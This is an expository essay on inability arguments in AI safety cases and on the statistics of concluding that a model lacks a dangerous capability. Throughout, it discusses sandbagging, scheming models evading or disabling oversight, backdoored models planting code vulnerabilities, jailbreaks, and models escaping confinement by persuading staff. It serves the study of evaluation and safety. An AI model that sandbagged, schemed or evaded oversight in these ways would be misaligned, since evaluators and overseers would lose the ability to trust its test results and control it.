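# How far a model's capabilities limit its harmful behaviour, whatever its dispositions

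## What it means to say that a model cannot do harm

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Connected to other software, it can also write and run code, browse the web and operate a computer. The companies that build these models must decide whether each new one is safe to release, and governments have begun to ask for the evidence. One reason developers give is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it is too weak to do serious damage even with no safeguards in place. This argument relies on a capability bound, a claim that a model cannot do a stated thing, under stated conditions, however anyone prompts or trains it and whatever aims it may have.

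According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024), developers in 2024 relied on this argument more than any other to show that their systems could not cause a catastrophe. The argument's strength depends on what "cannot" means for a program whose performance can change with the wording of a question, and on how anyone could establish that the program cannot do something.

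### Ability, disposition and opportunity

Suppose someone asks a model to break into an electricity company's network. The break-in can happen only if the model has the ability, the disposition and the opportunity. Ability means that it can find a weakness in the company's software, write code that exploits it, and get from the first machine to the ones that matter. Disposition here means that it goes along with the request instead of declining. (If nobody asked, it would have to start the attack for aims of its own.) Opportunity means that it has a connection to the network, tools for running code, enough time and attempts, and perhaps a password.

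Developers work on disposition when they train a model to refuse harmful requests, and on opportunity when they cut off its internet access. A limit on ability has the advantage that it holds regardless of who gives the orders or why. Refusal training can fail when a user falsely claims that a company hired him to test its defences, so that a model with no harmful disposition carries out the attack. It can also fail when a malicious user finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusal. And it gives little assurance if the model has picked up aims that its developer never intended and behaves well only while someone is watching. If the model lacks the ability to do the harm, the harm is prevented in all of these cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, lists inability as a ground for safety against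 both misuse by a person and misalignment, its term for cases where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.

A limit on capabilities helps prevent harm that takes skill to cause, but it does not prevent accidents. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, and burns the line out by overloading it. A weaker model is, if anything, more likely to make such a mistake, and they list better capabilities among the remedies.

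### What "can" means for a model

Philosophers have argued since the early twentieth century about what it means for a person to be able to do something. Much of that work applies to models even if we leave open whether a model is an agent in any serious sense.

On the simplest definition, a model can do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably does it. The word "reliably" excludes success by luck. A program that picked every word at random would have a minute chance of printing working attack code, but nobody would say it can write attack code. The definition requires only that some such conditions exist, because a model that has a skill may fail under one prompt and succeed under another that includes worked examples or asks it to write out its reasoning first.

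How reliably a model must succeed at a harmful task to count as capable of it depends on the harm. A success rate of one in a hundred would make a program useless for bookkeeping, but it may be enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times without anyone noticing.

This simple answer still lets in too much. Tell a model to output 57 whatever the question, then ask it for the sum of 23 and 34. It gives the right answer every time, and it is not adding. A model that has memorised the published solutions to a set of hacking exercises is in the same position: its score is high, and it may be helpless before an exercise it has not seen. The conditional analysis of model abilities repairs this with a clause about trying:

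> A model can do X if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across the instances of X where aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

Whether a model is "trying" in this sense depends on what best explains its output, not on whether it has a will or consciousness. As a rough behavioural check, the output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. If 23 is replaced by 24, a model that is adding will answer 58, while a model following the instruction to say 57 will still say 57. If the plus sign is replaced by the word "plus", the adding model will give the same answer as before, but a model picking random numbers between 50 and 60 will probably give a different one. An output can pass this check and still be wrong, in which case the model tried and failed.

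The check does not work for tasks like translation, where nearly any change to the input changes the task and so almost nothing irrelevant is left to vary. Behaviour alone also never fully shows which explanation is best, and for some abilities an evaluator may have to look at the computation inside the model.

When an evaluator tests for a harmful ability, the clause about trying determines which outputs count. The evaluator runs many instances of the task under several sets of conditions, discards every output that was not an attempt, including refusals, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If a model declines a thousand requests for malicious code, the evaluator learns nothing from those refusals about whether it can write malicious code. If only a handful of attempts remain, the evaluator has little basis for a conclusion either way. The evaluator would also have to discard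 outputs produced by sandbagging, in which a model scores below its ability on purpose or because someone trained it to, if the evaluator could recognise it.

The same clause helps explain the effects of safety training. Developers commonly finish training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between outputs to steer the model away from, for example, hate speech. On the conditional analysis, this mostly changes how often the model tries to do harm and leaves its success rate when it tries roughly unchanged. That fits what happens in practice, where safety training changes the model little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further training can undo it, and jailbreaks get around it.

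Suppose refusal training were so thorough that no prompt could make a model attempt X. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it sounds wrong to call the model able to do X. Philosophers discuss the same problem with people who could do something if they tried but cannot bring themselves to try. One way to amend the conditional is to ask whether the model has some action open to it that would result in its doing X, where an action is open to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. Perfect refusal would then count as inability. This inability would be fragile, because if the skill survives underneath, anyone who can retrain the model may be able to bring it out again.

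By this definition, to say that a model cannot do X is to claim that there is no set of conditions under which its attempts reliably succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to prove the ability, but the next prompt or tool might work however many others have failed. Much of the trouble with capability bounds comes from this asymmetry.

### Where the model ends and its surroundings begin

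All of this assumes a way to distinguish the model from the conditions around it. A strict convention, which suits the conditional analysis, counts only the parameters and architecture as the model. Together they define a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for each token that could come next. The rule for choosing among the high-scoring tokens, the developer's hidden instructions, the content filters and any tools are background conditions. The convention makes sense because evaluators vary these conditions from test to test. Something that stays fixed in every test and every use might as well count as part of the model. On this view, further training produces a new model, although a skill that appears after very little training was probably already present in the old one.

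Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2024) attribute capabilities to the whole "AI system" in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems. The system includes standing prompts, the prompts that chain several models together, and databases from which the model can look things up. They point out that a model with no skill at cyberattack might acquire it when its standing prompt contains the documentation for attack software. On the strict convention, this is the same model under better conditions, so it had the ability all along. In their view, it is a system with different capabilities, and a developer who changes the prompt that much may need a new audit. Either convention is workable, but a claim such as "it cannot attack networks" may be true of the system in the test and false of the model inside it.

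A related distinction is between having a general ability and being able to use it here and now. A pianist on a train still has the general ability to play the piano but cannot use it there. If a content filter caught every harmful output, the model behind it would keep its general ability to do harm but could not do harm in that deployment. Sharkey and colleagues make a finer distinction using what they call affordances, the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a system's environment gives it.

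- *Absolute capabilities* are everything the system could do given any affordances one cares to imagine. A chatbot saved on a disk and not running is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without an internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web, however good it would be at it.
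- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do after using its present affordances to get more. Their example is GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could, with a web browser, find its way to an online calculator.

Decisions by developers and regulators influence the computing power and data that go into training. Training produces the system's absolute capabilities and its propensities (the tendency to do one thing rather than another, here called disposition). The available affordances then determine which of those capabilities the system can exercise. The result is behaviour, which affects the world.

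Affordances grow when a developer distributes a system more widely, gives it tools and interfaces, lets it learn while connected to the outside world, or loosens its guardrails. None of these steps changes the system's absolute capabilities, but any of them can increase what it can do in its situation. This is why one of the framework's main recommendations is that developers submit to an audit before they expand a system's affordances. Conversely, a model training on a fixed body of text can only predict that text, so its contextual capabilities stay close to nil while its absolute capabilities may be growing quickly.

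A model with no network connection cannot break into the electricity company's systems today, but only because it lacks the opportunity, and someone could change that by connecting it. The distinction between ability and opportunity starts to fail for reachable capabilities, because a model that is good enough at obtaining access can create its own opportunity, for instance by persuading an employee or finding a hole in the software that confines it. Balesni and colleagues therefore regard missing affordances as a poor basis for claims of inability once systems become highly autonomous, since such a system might acquire them without anyone intending it to.

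### Inability, control and trustworthiness

A developer can argue that a system is safe because it is unable to do harm, but there are other possible grounds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets them out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and the paper discusses what one for an advanced AI system could contain.

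They explain the options by way of a robber and a diamond. Perhaps the robber will not steal the diamond because he is an infant and cannot walk. That is inability. Perhaps he is a grown man in jail, which corresponds to control: the system could do harm if left alone, and safeguards such as monitoring or isolation prevent it. Or perhaps he is free and perfectly capable of the theft but does not steal, which corresponds to trustworthiness. (Clymer and colleagues add deference, meaning reliance on credible AI advisers, for a time when systems have become too complex for people to judge.)

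An inability argument requires the strongest claim about what a model cannot do, but no claim about safeguards or the model's disposition. Clymer and colleagues want the claim to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power. A control argument also concerns ability, since it claims that neither the model nor its users can get past the safeguards. This is often easier to establish, but it holds only while the safeguards are in place, and a thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without monitoring. A trustworthiness argument concerns disposition. It is difficult to establish because good conduct during tests has to carry over to situations the tests did not cover, including rare inputs that trigger bad behaviour and occasions when a model that has been waiting for a chance to misbehave takes it.

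Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue that their systems were safe first on grounds of inability, then of control, and then of trustworthiness as the systems grew more powerful. In March 2024 they judged that current systems were utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any setting they were likely to end up in, but that judgement covered only that generation of models.

### The premises of the argument

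Clymer and colleagues divide the inability argument into claims that must all hold. Here, a red team is a group whose job is to attack a system or think like an attacker.

1. *The red team has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm if there were no restrictions.* This is false if a workable strategy is missing from the list. For a bioweapon the listed strategy might be a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a detailed recipe. Someone who gets help only with the one laboratory step that defeats him would be following another.
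2. *Failure at the proxy tasks implies inability to carry out those strategies.* Proxy tasks stand in for things too dangerous to test directly. One of the examples in *Safety Cases* is whether a system can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, as a stand-in for earning money and surviving on the internet. The premise is false if a system could fail the proxy and manage the real thing by some other route.
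3. *The system fails the proxy tasks even after training on them.* One success refutes this. It is the only premise that a test score addresses directly.
4. *The training reliably brings out whatever ability is there.* The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which people perform the task and the model learns from their demonstrations. It may miss an ability if the model would have done the task in a different way from the people, if the optimisation goes wrong, or if the examples are too few or too alike. A very advanced system might also manage to resist the training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, gives weaker evidence when it fails, because it does not directly reward intelligent exploration.
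5. *The system will stay unable for as long as it is in use.* It might learn on the job. Clymer and colleagues imagine a model that continues to train on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps towards a weapon that it had not known. If the developer has published the parameters, anyone can train the system further for the purpose.
6. *The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system.* No red team will find the best possible scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The premise fails if outsiders find a much better one after release, or if the system is a better planner than the people who tested it.

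A low score is therefore evidence for only one premise. The other five depend on judgement about attackers, training methods and the future. Clymer and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet understand well when fine-tuning reliably reveals an ability.

Their main remedy is a margin of safety. Evaluators test the system on component skills and on easier versions of the dangerous task to measure how far it is from being able to do the task itself. If it can barely manage the simplest version, a better prompt or scaffold is unlikely to close the gap. GPT-2, an early and weak language model, had a very wide margin. The other remedy is to keep monitoring the system after release, measure again as techniques improve, and withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. This works only if the developer still holds the parameters securely, so an inability argument that relies on it also relies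 partly on control. For an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, this second remedy is unavailable and the argument depends entirely on the margin.

Clymer and colleagues rate arguments from tests of dangerous capabilities as strong when a system falls far short of those capabilities, but say the arguments do not scale to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy, by value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as making enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

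### One argument from top to bottom

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) write out such an argument in full in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK AI Safety Institute. The template concerns cyberattacks and is a proof of concept that does not describe an actual model.

The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody could reliably link test scores to a numerical level of risk. They separate conventional attacks from novel ones, which resemble nothing seen before. Their template uses an inability argument only for conventional attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, it calls for monitoring after release and an emergency procedure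 for taking the system offline.

The *risk model* comes next. It combines an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, a technically minded person with no expertise in security uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and so performs at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next class of attacker up. The example uses a weak attacker because developers should look first at the ways to do harm that require the least capability from the system. A system that cannot help even there is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding cases.

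The *proxy tasks* are capture-the-flag exercises, a standard form of security training in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The template has one set for discovering weaknesses and one for exploiting them. A discovery task might require the model to identify which file in a program contains a flaw, and then which lines. Interpreting the scores requires a baseline, so the evaluators also need to know how novices and apprentices do on the same exercises using only internet search.

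The *test setting* also matters. Evaluators can let the system work alone, let it work with hints and supervision from a person, or give it to human volunteers and measure how much better they do. Unaided runs are useful even when the expected attacker is human, because someone with moderate technical skill could build an automated agent on top of the model that is more capable than that person would be in conversation with it. How much effort evaluators need to put into eliciting capabilities depends on the attacker in the risk model. If the attacker is sophisticated, they should keep revising prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little improvement.

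The *result* at the bottom of the argument is a statement of fact, for instance that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. The argument goes from this score to the claim that the system is poor at the exercises, then to the claim that it cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice when attacking real infrastructure, and finally, together with similar results for the other risk models, to the claim that it poses no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks. Each step relies on a supporting claim that somebody has to defend.

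Goemans and colleagues record the ways in which those claims can fail, which they call defeaters:

- Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may omit real ones.
- Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick exercises that the system happens to do badly on.
- Skills can combine. A system with middling scores on separate exercises may do better, when it puts the skills together, than the average suggests.
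- Attackers who find a better way to use a model have every reason to keep quiet about it. A state may own a private collection of software flaws that makes better training material than anything the evaluators had.
- Harm from a novel attack may arrive faster than the monitoring can catch it, and a developer may be slow to withdraw a profitable product.

Setting the passing score well below the level that would be worrying, which is again a margin of safety, partly addresses several of these problems. The human baseline may be the weakest part of the case. Volunteers in a study do not have the motives of real attackers or work under the same constraints, and Goemans and colleagues accept that the lack of reliable data on how much models help people makes the whole case less credible.

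The template also treats each claim as either true or false. A developer would be more confident of some claims than of others, and the doubts add up over a long chain of claims. If ten independent claims each had a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60 per cent.

### Two forms of the argument for misaligned models

Goemans and colleagues had human attackers in mind. When the worry is the model's own aims, the inability argument can take two forms, and Balesni and colleagues set them side by side. They are concerned with scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, and they split the risk into factors:

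P(scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, given that it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome follows, given that it will scheme)

The middle factor is disposition. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of measuring it too immature to base a safety case on, but an inability argument does not need that measurement. Setting the middle factor to 1 assumes the worst about the model's aims, and the risk still cannot exceed either of the other two factors. If the evidence showed at most a 2 per cent chance that the system can scheme, the risk would also be at most 2 per cent. Balesni and colleagues warn that any real numbers would currently be badly calibrated, so the formula is mainly useful for showing which factor a given piece of evidence bears on.

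*Harm inability* concerns the last factor, and means that even a scheming system that nobody tried to stop would lack the skill to cause the unacceptable outcome. This is the direct form of the claim that a model cannot do harm. The evidence for it resembles the evidence used for misuse, such as tests of weapons knowledge, hacking, persuasion and the capacity to operate alone. Balesni and colleagues add abilities that misuse tests tend to leave out, such as planting flaws in the developer's own infrastructure, distorting the results of safety research, or talking a powerful individual into some extreme step. Evaluators have to think of every ability that could lead to catastrophe, and there is no agreed procedure for showing that they have.

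*Scheming inability* addresses the first factor and avoids that burden. The argument is that the system lacks a reasoning skill that every harm of this kind requires. The system would have to realise that someone with opposing goals has influence over whether it achieves its own, conclude that it should play along for the time being, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and then act on that conclusion. If it cannot do this, there is no need to list the catastrophes it might have schemed towards. The result also supports other tests, because a system that cannot scheme will not deliberately hide its abilities from evaluators. However, using the result to support the test of scheming itself would be circular.

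The prerequisite form loses some of the appeal of a limit on ability. It does not cover a malicious user, who can do the scheming himself and use the model for the labour. It also holds only if harm of this kind always requires the missing skill, and Balesni and colleagues note an exception, which is that researchers have trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. Such a model needs no plan of its own, because whoever trained it supplied one. To address this exception, a developer would have to show that nobody had tampered with the training data, that the model could not do serious harm even after such tampering, or that safeguards would catch it.

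The prerequisite form also stops applying to models first, partly for a logical reason. A model cannot do a harm before it has the skills the harm requires, but it may well have those skills long before it can do the harm. Developers also want a useful assistant to reason strategically about other people's goals, so they have little incentive to hold that skill back. Already in 2024 Balesni and colleagues described the leading systems as close to being able to reason in this way, although so far only in a form that attentive overseers could easily detect. The direct form has lasted longer. In 2025 Shah and colleagues still thought it appropriate for the models of the time, which they judged unable to cause severe harm even if they tried, but added that it "may stop applying soon".

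## What a run of failed attempts can prove

Only one premise of the inability argument, that the system fails its proxy tasks, rests directly on a test score. Suppose evaluators give a model a hacking exercise 300 times and it fails every time. A model's output is partly random, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually fail all 300 too. The failures can therefore show that the success rate is probably small, but not that it is zero. A short calculation gives a figure for how small.

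### The limit after zero successes

Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in the next, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. By convention, evaluators reject any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

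> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three, and Kaur (2026) traces it to a 1983 article in a medical journal in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. With 300 failures, the limit is about 1 per cent. This means that a model with a success rate of 1 per cent or more would fail all 300 attempts less than one time in twenty. We cannot conclude from this alone that there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test.

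Whether a 1 per cent success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts someone can make. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent.

| Failures, with no success | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
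| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

An evaluator who runs only as many trials as the attacker will make attempts has shown very little, even if every trial fails. At the upper confidence limit for the success rate, the attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To get that figure down to 5 per cent, the evaluator needs about 58 failed trials for every attempt the attacker will make.

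These figures are pessimistic, partly because the formula for repeated attempts gives an upper limit when the attempts are correlated, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that a model has a 1 per cent chance against every target, or that it always beats one target in a hundred and never beats the others. In the second case, a hundred attempts on the same target are no better than one. They also point out that a correct answer among many attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, but someone with a hundred different recipes for a pathogen, one of them correct, may have no way to tell which. Failed attempts can also alert the victim.

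### Chains of steps

Repeated attempts make harm more likely, but a task that needs many steps in sequence makes it less likely. If a task takes 32 independent steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the task is 0.95^32, or about 19 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, the chance falls below half at 69 steps. A model that is slightly unreliable at each step may still carry out a long attack if it can try repeatedly.

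*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this calculation "only a baseline". It treats every error as final, but an agent that mistypes a command can often read the error message and try again. If the agent in the 32-step task notices and repairs four mistakes in five, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 5 to 1 per cent, and the chance of finishing rises from 19 to 72 per cent. The steps also depend on one another. An early misunderstanding can spoil every later step, and an agent that has got through the first ten steps is probably working on a task that suits it.

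The answer therefore depends largely on how well agents recover from mistakes, and the evidence is mixed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat the action that had failed. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

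The philosopher Toby Ord applied the simple calculation to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50 per cent time horizon. If each minute of human work carries the same risk of failure, the model should succeed a quarter of the time at tasks twice as long as its horizon, and an eighth of the time at tasks three times as long. Ord withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data. Models succeed more often at long tasks, and less often at short ones, than they would if the risk were constant.

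The difference is large enough to matter for a capability bound. For a task eight times as long as the horizon, the predicted success rate is 0.4 per cent if the risk of failure is constant, but about 9 per cent with a curve of the shape Hamilton found typical. The 9 per cent figure is uncertain because, as Ord warns, curves that fit the data about equally well differ greatly for very short and very long tasks.

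The reason for the better results on long tasks is also unsettled. Ord concluded that the risk of failure falls as an agent progresses through a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. If some tasks suit models better than others of the same length, the long tasks that models complete will mostly be the ones that suit them, and the curve will flatten even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. On either account, multiplying the success rates of the steps can greatly underestimate a model's chance of completing a long task, so it is a poor basis for claiming that the model cannot do it.

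### Setting a threshold in advance

Evaluators usually want to show that a model's success rate is below some level that matters for policy. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats this as a one-sided statistical test. The evaluator fixes a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes, k. The evaluator may conclude that the true rate is below p₀ if a model with a success rate of exactly p₀ would rarely produce so few successes. With a threshold of 1 per cent and the usual 5 per cent significance level, this takes 299 trials if the model never succeeds and 473 if it succeeds once.

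Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, which lets an evaluator stop early. After each trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far would be at an unacceptable success rate and at an acceptable one. Testing ends when the ratio of those probabilities crosses a limit set beforehand. They calculate that this takes up to 40 per cent fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. The evaluator has to set the limits before testing because an evaluator who stops whenever the results look good will clear too many models.

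Testing for many abilities also makes it more likely that at least one test will wrongly clear the model. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on twenty unrelated abilities, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance of at least one wrong clearance is then 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi consider, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with twenty abilities each test needs about 600 failures instead of 300. They report that several widely cited findings that a model lacked a dangerous capability had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

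### How far a clean result should shift belief

A threshold test ends in a pass or a fail, whereas Kaur asks how much a clean result should change our minds. Take two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial produces harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. A single harmless trial then has probability 1 − q₁ on the first hypothesis and 1 − q₀ on the second. For n independent harmless trials, the ratio of the two probabilities is

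> [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

We multiply our earlier odds that the model is dangerous by this likelihood ratio to get the new odds. If the ratio is close to 1, we have learned almost nothing from the test.

Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. If "dangerous" means a harm rate of 1 per cent and "acceptable" means half of that, a clean result is 0.073 times as likely from a dangerous model as from an acceptable one. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 7 per cent. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the ratio is 0.77 and the chance is still about 44 per cent. The same clean result is therefore very weak evidence when the harm is rare, though it is good evidence when the harm is common. Kaur calculates that a regulator who starts from even odds and counts a wrongly released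 model as a hundred times worse than a needless delay would need 915 clean prompts for the first comparison and 9,204 for the second.

Kaur writes from the research arm of APIsec, a security company that may have a commercial interest in how developers test their models, but the algebra is correct and anyone can check it. One conclusion drawn from it is misleading. Kaur claims that at a 1 per cent harm rate, a run with no harms carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm, and so outweighs it. But a single harm in 520 prompts gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.15, which also favours the acceptable hypothesis, because a model with a 1 per cent harm rate would have produced about five. Kaur's own discussion of the formula implies that both results point the same way. With 520 prompts and the same two-to-one ratio of rates, the higher rate must be between about 0.13 and 0.27 per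 cent for a single harm to count against the model and a run with no harms to outweigh it.

In the AdvBench example, a clean result may consist entirely of refusals, which are not attempts and so are no evidence of inability. The formula works better for ability if a trial is a whole campaign in which a skilled team tries to get the model to perform the task. If q₁ is the chance that a campaign succeeds with a model that has the ability, and a model without it never succeeds (q₀ = 0), the ratio becomes (1 − q₁)^n. When q₁ is 0.9, two independent failures reduce the odds that the model has the ability by a factor of 100. When q₁ is 0.1, the same reduction takes 44 independent failures. Kaur insists that a hundred prompts in which an expert builds on each reply count as one trial, and that a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

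Kaur recommends estimating q₁ by running the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on a sample known to be positive. Developers often have such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. Without that figure, a reader cannot tell how much evidence of inability, if any, a failed campaign provides.

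### When the trials are not independent

Everything so far assumes independent trials, and no other assumption in the calculation matters as much. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where members of one household tend to give similar answers. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts, then for estimating a success rate n attempts are worth only

> n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

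independent ones. However large n becomes, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten. At a correlation of 1, where all the attempts succeed together or fail together, they are worth one.

Real test results are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks and call the assumption of independence in METR's original statistical model "certainly wrong". Zhao cites their finding that when a model attempted the same task several times, the results were unanimous in 83 per cent of cases, against about 60 per cent expected under independence. Much of this agreement can arise because some tasks are too hard for a given model and others are easy. Bay and Yearick found almost no correlation between attempts at a single problem once they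 had allowed for its difficulty. If that holds for dangerous tasks, 300 failures at one exercise limit the model's success rate to about 1 per cent for that exercise under those conditions, but are little evidence about its success rate on a different exercise.

Using many different exercises helps, but it helps less if they are variations on a few templates. In one of Kaur's illustrations, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 within each template, the effective number of trials is only 29 per cent of the actual number.

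Repeated failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when a single cause could explain all of them. A bug in the scoring script might mark every answer wrong, or the test machine might block a connection that the exercise requires. The model may also recognise that it is being tested and perform below its ability throughout. If one decision to underperform affects every trial, a thousand failures provide little more information than one.

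This can be made exact. Suppose that a model with the ability has a probability h of underperforming in the whole test, and otherwise succeeds on each trial with probability q. The chance that it fails all n trials is

> h + (1 − h)(1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first does not change. With h at 30 per cent and q at 20 per cent, the chance is 86 per cent after one trial, 38 per cent after ten and 31 per cent after twenty, and it never falls below 30 per cent. Evaluators who start with even odds that the model has the ability cannot lower their estimate below about 23 per cent by adding trials. Kaur reaches the same conclusion more generally. If the model adopts one policy that determines all its answers, the results cannot contain more information about its ability than that policy does.

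Evaluators also can't tell from a long series of failures that this has happened. They normally estimate a correlation from how successes and failures cluster, which is impossible if every attempt fails. They need other evidence, such as experiments in which researchers train a model to underperform and then try to recover the ability. So a claim about inability, which was supposed to hold whatever the model's disposition, can depend on an assumption about its disposition during the test.

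Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out harmful behaviour that an attacker keeps dormant until testing ends. This is a reason to check for tampering and to keep monitoring a system after approval. But the proof does not estimate how often such behaviour occurs, so it is weak grounds for doubting a test of an ordinary model that nobody has reason to think has been tampered with.

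### Whether tests can ever show an upper limit

Some researchers see a more fundamental difficulty than dependent trials. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish only a lower limit on what a model can do. They see no principled way to tell whether evaluators have brought out the model's best performance, since another prompt, scaffold or round of training might always do better. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

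Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5 per cent of a set of software flaws in one test. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. More trials under the original conditions would have made the 5 per cent estimate more precise without showing that the model could reach 71 per cent. They add that a model may pick up a missing skill from material it reads during a task, so a model that fails each part of a dangerous task in a test may still complete the whole task.

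*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by an international group of researchers, takes the milder position that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability. The word "yet" suggests that better methods might solve the problem, whereas Barnett and Thiergart consider it fundamental to any approach that measures ability by observing behaviour.

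*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes the opposite view. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper limit on the harm particular models will do in a particular deployment. For human misuse, the evaluators need only be better than the likely misusers at getting dangerous work out of the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try. If outsiders publish a better scaffold, the red team can use it too.

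The two positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess misuse of an existing model if evaluators consistently outperformed attackers, though they doubt that current evaluators do. They are right that a failed test cannot establish a limit on what a model could do with any tools and any training. But evidence can support a narrower claim about named attackers, a fixed deployment and a limited period. The positions differ mainly over models that pursue their own aims, because such a model may be better at using its abilities than any evaluator is at bringing them out.

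The margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend answers part of the objection. If every route to a harm requires some simpler skill, a model cannot cause the harm more often than it manages the skill, so repeated failure at the skill also limits how often the model could cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart's example suggests how wide the margin should be. The new scaffold raised the odds of success about 46-fold. Nobody knows whether such a gain would carry over to other tasks, but if it did, it would raise a 1 per cent success rate to about 32 per cent, and a 0.01 per cent rate to less than 0.5 per cent.

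A margin can mislead if its scale doesn't match how difficult tasks are for models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take a person from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models. A model that can manage three-minute tasks may therefore be close to managing half-hour ones, even though the margin looks tenfold. Margins also shrink as models improve, and several tests that once looked safely out of reach are now within reach.

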